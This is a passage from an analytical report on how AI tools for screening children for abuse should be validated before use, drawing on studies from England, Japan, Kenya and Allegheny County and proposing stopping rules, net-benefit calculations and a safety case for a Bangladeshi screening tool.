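The next step is to run the tool on existing records of real children, inside a secure setting where the developer sends in the software and only totals come out. Poor results at this stage can be enough to end a project. According to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care built models from the records of four English councils to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child would later need a protection plan. The researchers had decided beforehand that a model needed a precision (another name for PPV) of 65% to count as a success, and none reached it. On average, the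 models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten flags were wrong. Adding text from social workers' reports didn't reliably help, which is a reason for caution about a tool that gets most of its measured benefit from text.

A Japanese project also stopped at this stage. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) describes a government tool to help staff decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. Its developers had trained it on about 5,000 abuse records. In 2024, child consultation centres in ten local areas tried it on 100 past cases. Their managers thought the score was too low in 41 cases, too high in 13 and too vague to use in 8. One problem was that staff could record whether a child had an injury but not how bad it was.

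The managers were reacting to scores they had already seen, and they could have been wrong themselves, so a newspaper headline went too far in turning this into a 60% error rate. But 41 scores that looked too low were a good reason to stop. The government postponed the release, although the project had cost about 1 billion yen. It hasn't given up on the idea. In January 2026 the Children and Families Agency invited bids for work that includes new nationwide AI tools for these centres (*Japanese Government Procurement*, 2026).

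ShishuRaksha AI would have trouble at this step because old case files are unlikely to contain both its questionnaires and a drawing of a house, a tree and a person. Studies that have followed children for other reasons may be a better source. Researchers at Orygen, an Australian youth mental health institute, built a model of first suicide attempts using data from a long-running study that included more than 600 suicidal children aged 9 and 10 (*New AI model can predict children at highest risk*, 2026).

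A team can also test the tool on a related population, such as adults who remember childhood abuse, who can consent for themselves without a guardian knowing. Several hundred young adults could write about their childhoods, answer adult versions of the questionnaires and report in confidence what happened to them. The sample should include people who had other hardships, such as a parent's death, but were not abused. If the tool can't distinguish them from people who were abused, it is unlikely to do better with nine-year-olds, and the project should stop.

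Success would prove less, because adults have had years to find words for what happened and because their own memories serve as the reference standard. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) points out that children often remember maltreatment poorly or selectively.

### From a silent trial to live use

The next step is a silent trial on real children, with the scores hidden from everyone who handles their cases. It can show how many children abandon the questionnaire halfway and what share of a school's students the tool flags. If trained interviewers also assess the children without knowing the scores, the trial gives the first estimates of sensitivity and specificity from the population the tool is meant for. Before the trial starts, the team should write down which results would end the project.

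The team can then run the tool alongside whatever the school already does. Teachers raise concerns as usual, and professionals assess every child flagged by the teachers or the tool, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pupils are abused, and the teachers notice 15 of them while the tool flags 20 of them. If the teachers had already noticed 12 of those 20, the tool adds only eight, and the school has to accept all its false alarms to find them. A team that looked only at the tool's sensitivity of 40% would miss this. If the tool adds hardly any cases, the team has no reason to continue.

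Live use should begin in a few schools, ideally picked at random from those willing to take part, so that the others can serve as a comparison group. Monitoring has to continue afterwards because both the software and the children change, and good test results can't replace it. Stamatis and colleagues audited real conversations with the Ash chatbot and also tried four published safety tests. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, yet the audit still found failures.

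Kishimoto and Kudo want agencies to set criteria in advance for continuing or stopping a project. They argue that Japanese officials find it very hard to end a project, even when they can see that it isn't working. In England, the Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* likewise treats a tool's retirement as one of the stages to plan for.

### Asking children about abuse

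Koli and Jely ruled out collecting data from abused children at this stage, but other researchers have asked children about abuse on a large scale. *I never expected that it would happen* (Devries, Child and colleagues, 2015) describes a survey of more than 3,700 Ugandan primary school children about physical, sexual and emotional violence, which was part of a trial of a programme to prevent violence in schools.

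The trial's protocol, *The Good Schools Toolkit to prevent violence against children*, offered every child a meeting with a trained counsellor, whatever the child had disclosed. The team told a district official about severe cases and took children with urgent needs straight to a health centre. The overwhelming majority of children were relieved to be able to talk, according to a finding quoted in *Potentially traumatic events, coping strategies and associations with mental health and well-being*, a study of young people in eastern Congo.

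So careful researchers can ask these questions in a poor country. But the Ugandan team was testing a programme that might directly reduce violence in those schools, and that is a better reason to question a child than testing software is.

Consent is harder. Researchers normally need a guardian's permission as well as the child's own agreement, called assent. In a study of abuse, the guardian may be the abuser. Asking for permission could alert him, and he can refuse. Refusals would also bias the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pupils are abused, and guardians refuse permission for 60% of them and for 20% of the others. The study would include 780 pupils, only 20 of them abused, and the 30 missing abused pupils would probably include many of those whose guardians have the most to hide.

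Under the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) guidelines, an ethics committee may waive the guardian's permission if the research isn't feasible without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. A study of abuse screening could probably meet the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because asking a child about violence poses more than minimal risk if the abuser might hear about it. Even with a waiver, an adult from outside the family should look after the child's interests.

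Some researchers reduce this danger by describing their subject vaguely. The protocol for *Interrupting the intergenerational cycle of violence*, a South African study of young adults and their families, presents the research as a study of well-being and mixes questions about violence with other questions. This protects participants from retribution, but they consent without knowing everything the researchers want to learn. The team also planned to employ a full-time social worker during the fieldwork to handle legally required referrals.

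Researchers should tell children before an interview that some disclosures can't be kept secret. In *If he could speak, he would be able to point out*, a study of violence against children with disabilities in Uganda and Malawi, the researchers referred every disclosure of severe physical violence, and of sexual violence against a child under the age of consent. For less urgent concerns, they offered a referral but didn't insist. They explained this rule when they asked for consent. Some children will say less after hearing it, so the study will miss some cases, but withholding the rule would deceive children about what will happen if they disclose violence.

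### A hidden flag on a child in danger

Suppose the tool flags a girl during a silent trial and she is in fact being abused. The researchers have a warning on file, but the people who could help her can't see it.

One defence is that an untested score isn't knowledge, and that acting on it could send an investigator to an innocent family. This is a reasonable argument for not acting on the score, but it doesn't justify ignoring the girl's answers. If she has written that her uncle beats her, the researchers have that information however the software scores it. A trained person who can't see the scores should therefore read every child's answers the same day and act on any sign of danger. The trial still works because the tool's score stays hidden.

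That leaves children with high scores whose answers look harmless to the reader. Interviewing every child soon after the screening would protect them best, but it is expensive. Otherwise, an independent monitor could compare the hidden scores with the interviews as they come in, and end the secrecy if the flags prove mostly right. A team that can't help the children it identifies shouldn't begin the trial.

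People also disagree about whether such children should take part in research at all. Some would shield them because an abused child has little power to refuse an adult and may suffer for having talked. But CIOMS says researchers must include children in health research unless there is a good scientific reason to leave them out. Excluding them also carries a risk, because a charity can still install a tool that nobody has tested on children like them. The charity is then in effect testing the tool on every child it screens, with no counsellor on hand and nobody counting the mistakes.

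Whether to run a study depends partly on whether anyone will use the tool without one. If nobody will, the children lose little if no study is run. In Bangladesh, where a charity may be able to adopt the tool without a regulator's approval, a small, closely supervised study is probably safer than no study.

### A tool that went through the stages

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced an AI tool in roughly this way. AI Consult uses a language model to review a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that Penda's quality team then checked 100 random cases. One had too few notes to judge, and the team found no harmful advice in the other 99. By the rule of three,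 up to about 3% of the advice could still have been harmful.

Clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The next version ran automatically and showed a green, yellow or red light. In early testing, red alerts kept appearing for gaps in patients' histories that these clinics couldn't realistically fill, and closing one alert could trigger another. An accuracy study on stored records would not have revealed either problem.

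Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so a team that relied on AI ratings would have seen a larger benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues work for Penda, for OpenAI, which made the model, or for the county government.

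In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts again preferred the notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may help patients somewhat or not at all.

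The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The alerts were a selected group from a later version of the tool, so the figure doesn't contradict the clean audit of 99 cases, but it does show that the audit could rule out little.

The medical information service Epocrates estimates that detecting a modest improvement in such clinics would take more than 100,000 patients. An abuse screening trial would also have to be large. It would need about 35,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat injuries from 1.0% to 0.8%, and more if it assigned whole schools instead of individual children. Most developers will never run such a trial, so most decisions will have to rest on accuracy and how staff behave.

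### Risk scores in child protection

Child protection agencies have more experience with such tools than schools do. Allegheny County's hotline model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, scores reports of possible neglect from 1 to 20 based on the risk that a court will remove the child from home. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), the tool recommends an investigation when the score is 17 or more and the family has a child aged 16 or under, and staff need a supervisor's approval to override it. It recommends against an investigation when the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, and staff can override that on their own. Staff can therefore correct a score that is wrongly low more easily than one that is wrongly high.

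*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), an independent evaluation, compared about 20,000 children reported after the county introduced a newer version of the tool with about 31,000 reported before it had any tool. Among children whose reports staff chose to investigate, the share removed from home within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points. The share also fell by 1.5 points among children with more serious reports, which the law requires staff to investigate whatever the score, so at most part of the 2.7-point fall is due to the tool. The county had also changed other policies, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic, when children may have had less contact with the teachers and doctors who make many reports.

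The sharpest disagreement about the county's tool is over race. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) criticises the tool and describes how an unfair high-risk label can start a long fight to keep a child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is more favourable. It reports that before the tool was introduced, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals.

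Both findings could be right, because a score can be biased and still lead to fairer decisions than staff made without it. But the second finding comes partly from people with a stake in the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) lists Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan among those who prepared its account of how the tool was developed.

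The best evidence of benefit comes from the trial by Grimon and Mills (n = 4,681). Teams of social workers in one American county could see a similar score for a random set of reported families while deciding whom to investigate. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The number of investigations didn't rise, either overall or for children with high scores. Grimon and Mills conclude from the teams' notes that the score let staff spend less effort on a family's history and more on what had changed.

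An accuracy study couldn't have predicted this, because the benefit came from how experienced teams used the score alongside their own information. The result therefore gives little support to a tool for a lone school counsellor. The tool's lead developer also helps run the research programme that the trial belongs to, and the model was trained on years of real child protection records.

When a child dies, an agency also needs to be able to find out what part the tool played. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a four-year-old girl in Mie Prefecture had died after officials relied on an AI assessment and left her at home. Kishimoto and Kudo give a different sequence. A nursery reported possible abuse in February 2022, and staff decided against custody. The software produced its result the next day, more than a year before she died. It showed that officials had taken children into custody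 in 39% of similar past cases, which measures past practice, not danger. Login records were part of the evidence that staff hadn't consulted the software on the day of the decision, and any live tool should keep such records.

### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity don't settle whether a school should use a tool, because missing an abused child and flagging another child by mistake aren't equally bad. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

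net benefit = true positives per person − false positives per person × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the risk of abuse above which a referral does more good than harm. If p is 0.1, each false alarm subtracts one-ninth of what a correct referral adds. Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero.

Suppose 5% of children are abused, p is 0.1, and the tool performs as well as in the synthetic test, with a sensitivity of 0.707 and a specificity of 0.878. Then

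0.707 × 0.05 − 0.122 × 0.95 × 1/9 = +0.022

This is worth as much as finding 22 abused children per 1,000 with no false alarms. If the real sensitivity is 0.40 and the real specificity 0.80, the result is about −0.001, and the school would do slightly better by referring nobody. Sidders and colleagues measured similar values, 37% and 81%, for a set of three tools in Argentine schools.

| Risk at which referral is worthwhile (p) | Refer every child | Tool with synthetic figures | Tool with the lower figures |
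|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | +29 | +10 |
| 0.10 | −56 | +22 | −1 |
| 0.20 | −188 | +6 | −28 |

The table gives net benefit per 1,000 children at 5% prevalence. A developer with only synthetic data can't know which of the last two columns is closer to the truth.

Net benefit is positive exactly when PPV is higher than p. PPV is 23% with the synthetic figures and 9.5% with the lower ones, so the second tool narrowly fails at p = 0.1. A team can use this to set a stopping rule before a silent trial. For example, with a specificity of 80% and the same prevalence and p, the tool needs a sensitivity above 42% to have a positive net benefit. Prevalence matters as much as accuracy. If only 2% of children are abused, even the synthetic figures give a net benefit of only 1 per 1,000.

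Choosing p is a value judgement, and people who know what happens to a child after a referral in that district should make it. A positive result isn't enough to justify deployment if teachers do better without the tool.

### Should anyone use a tool before real validation?

Some people would allow no use of a tool until it has worked on real cases. Michael Sanders, who led What Works when it published the English results, told Community Care that anyone who says such models work must now publish how well they perform. The case for waiting is strongest where services are scarce, because false alarms use up the time of the few people who could help. But waiting delays deployment, and a poor country may wait many years for a proper study.

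Others would accept an untested tool where the alternative is no screening, and they can argue that demanding the best evidence leaves children with nothing. FREOPP, an American think tank, makes a related argument for predictive models in child welfare, which is that warning signs are often spread across separate records that nobody sees together. But those models are built from real records, so the argument doesn't carry over to a tool with no real data behind it. Teachers and relatives also notice some abuse already without a tool, and the lower figures in the net benefit table show that an untested tool can be worse than none.

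Attaching conditions to such use can make it less risky. A review described in the University of Oxford Department of Education's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children's social care* concludes that nobody should use these techniques without proper ethical oversight, and recommends national standards. But if a tool's error rate hasn't been measured, ethical oversight can't supply it.

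A third group objects to some uses however accurate the tool is. In the What Works study, 34% of 129 social workers said that agencies shouldn't use predictive models in their field at all. One reason is that a family may come under suspicion because of what similar families did, and another is that parents can't argue with a score as they can with a person's stated reasons. But people also judge families by their history, and the Allegheny results suggest that they may do so less evenly without a score. The objection is more convincing against letting software act alone than against using it to inform a person's decision.

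### Matching the evidence to the use

These positions conflict less when applied to a specific use. Each row of the table except the last assumes the evidence in the rows above it.

| Use | What an error does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research only, with no real child's score acted on | Misleads the developers | Tests on synthetic cases |
| Suggesting questions for a counsellor to ask | Wastes time or upsets a child | Review by local clinicians and a pilot of the wording |
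| Ordering a waiting list on which every child will be seen | Makes an urgent case wait longer | A silent trial in which the ranking beats the existing order, plus a maximum wait for everyone |
| Recommending referrals to someone who decides | Puts a family under suspicion or misses a child | Local error rates, a net benefit above that of current practice, and proof that staff catch planted errors |
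| Automatic referral | Starts an investigation that nobody has judged necessary | A randomised trial showing that children end up safer |
| Reassurance that a child is at low risk | Leaves an abused child without help | Very high sensitivity, measured on hundreds of true cases |

No study described here supports automatic referral. Grimon and Mills didn't test a group in which the software decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. Their estimates suggest that the software alone would have done worse than staff who had the score.

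A low score offers little reassurance. With the lower figures above, a child who isn't flagged still has a 3.8% chance of being abused, compared with 5% before the screening. ShishuRaksha AI has evidence only for the first row, although its design includes referrals and a low-risk label for children who score below 0.25.

### What an honest safety case would say

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways have long written safety cases. The author starts with one overall claim, breaks it into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and lists what could prove it wrong. Reviewers can then challenge the weakest step, and a good overall score can't make up for a gap in the argument.

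For ShishuRaksha AI, the overall claim might be that recommending referrals in Bangladeshi schools does more good than harm. The author would then have to fill in this table:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The tool finds enough abused children | None from real children, and the synthetic results come from stand-in models |
| Local services can handle the false alarms | None, because the real specificity and prevalence are unknown |
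| Children understand the questions | A Bangla study of the SDQ, but none cited for the CPSS |
| Counsellors notice wrong scores | None |
| A referral leaves a child safer | None |
| Someone will notice if the tool fails | None, because nobody has run it in a school |

An honest author would conclude that the case for referrals fails despite the AUC of 0.874, and would have to mention that this AUC is above the ceiling calculated earlier.

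The same author could defend the narrower claim that researchers can keep testing the software on invented cases without endangering any child. But Koli and Jely have published their code, so a charity could, without telling them, install it and start screening children. The safety case would have to explain what prevents this, and the disclaimer at the end of each report wouldn't be enough.
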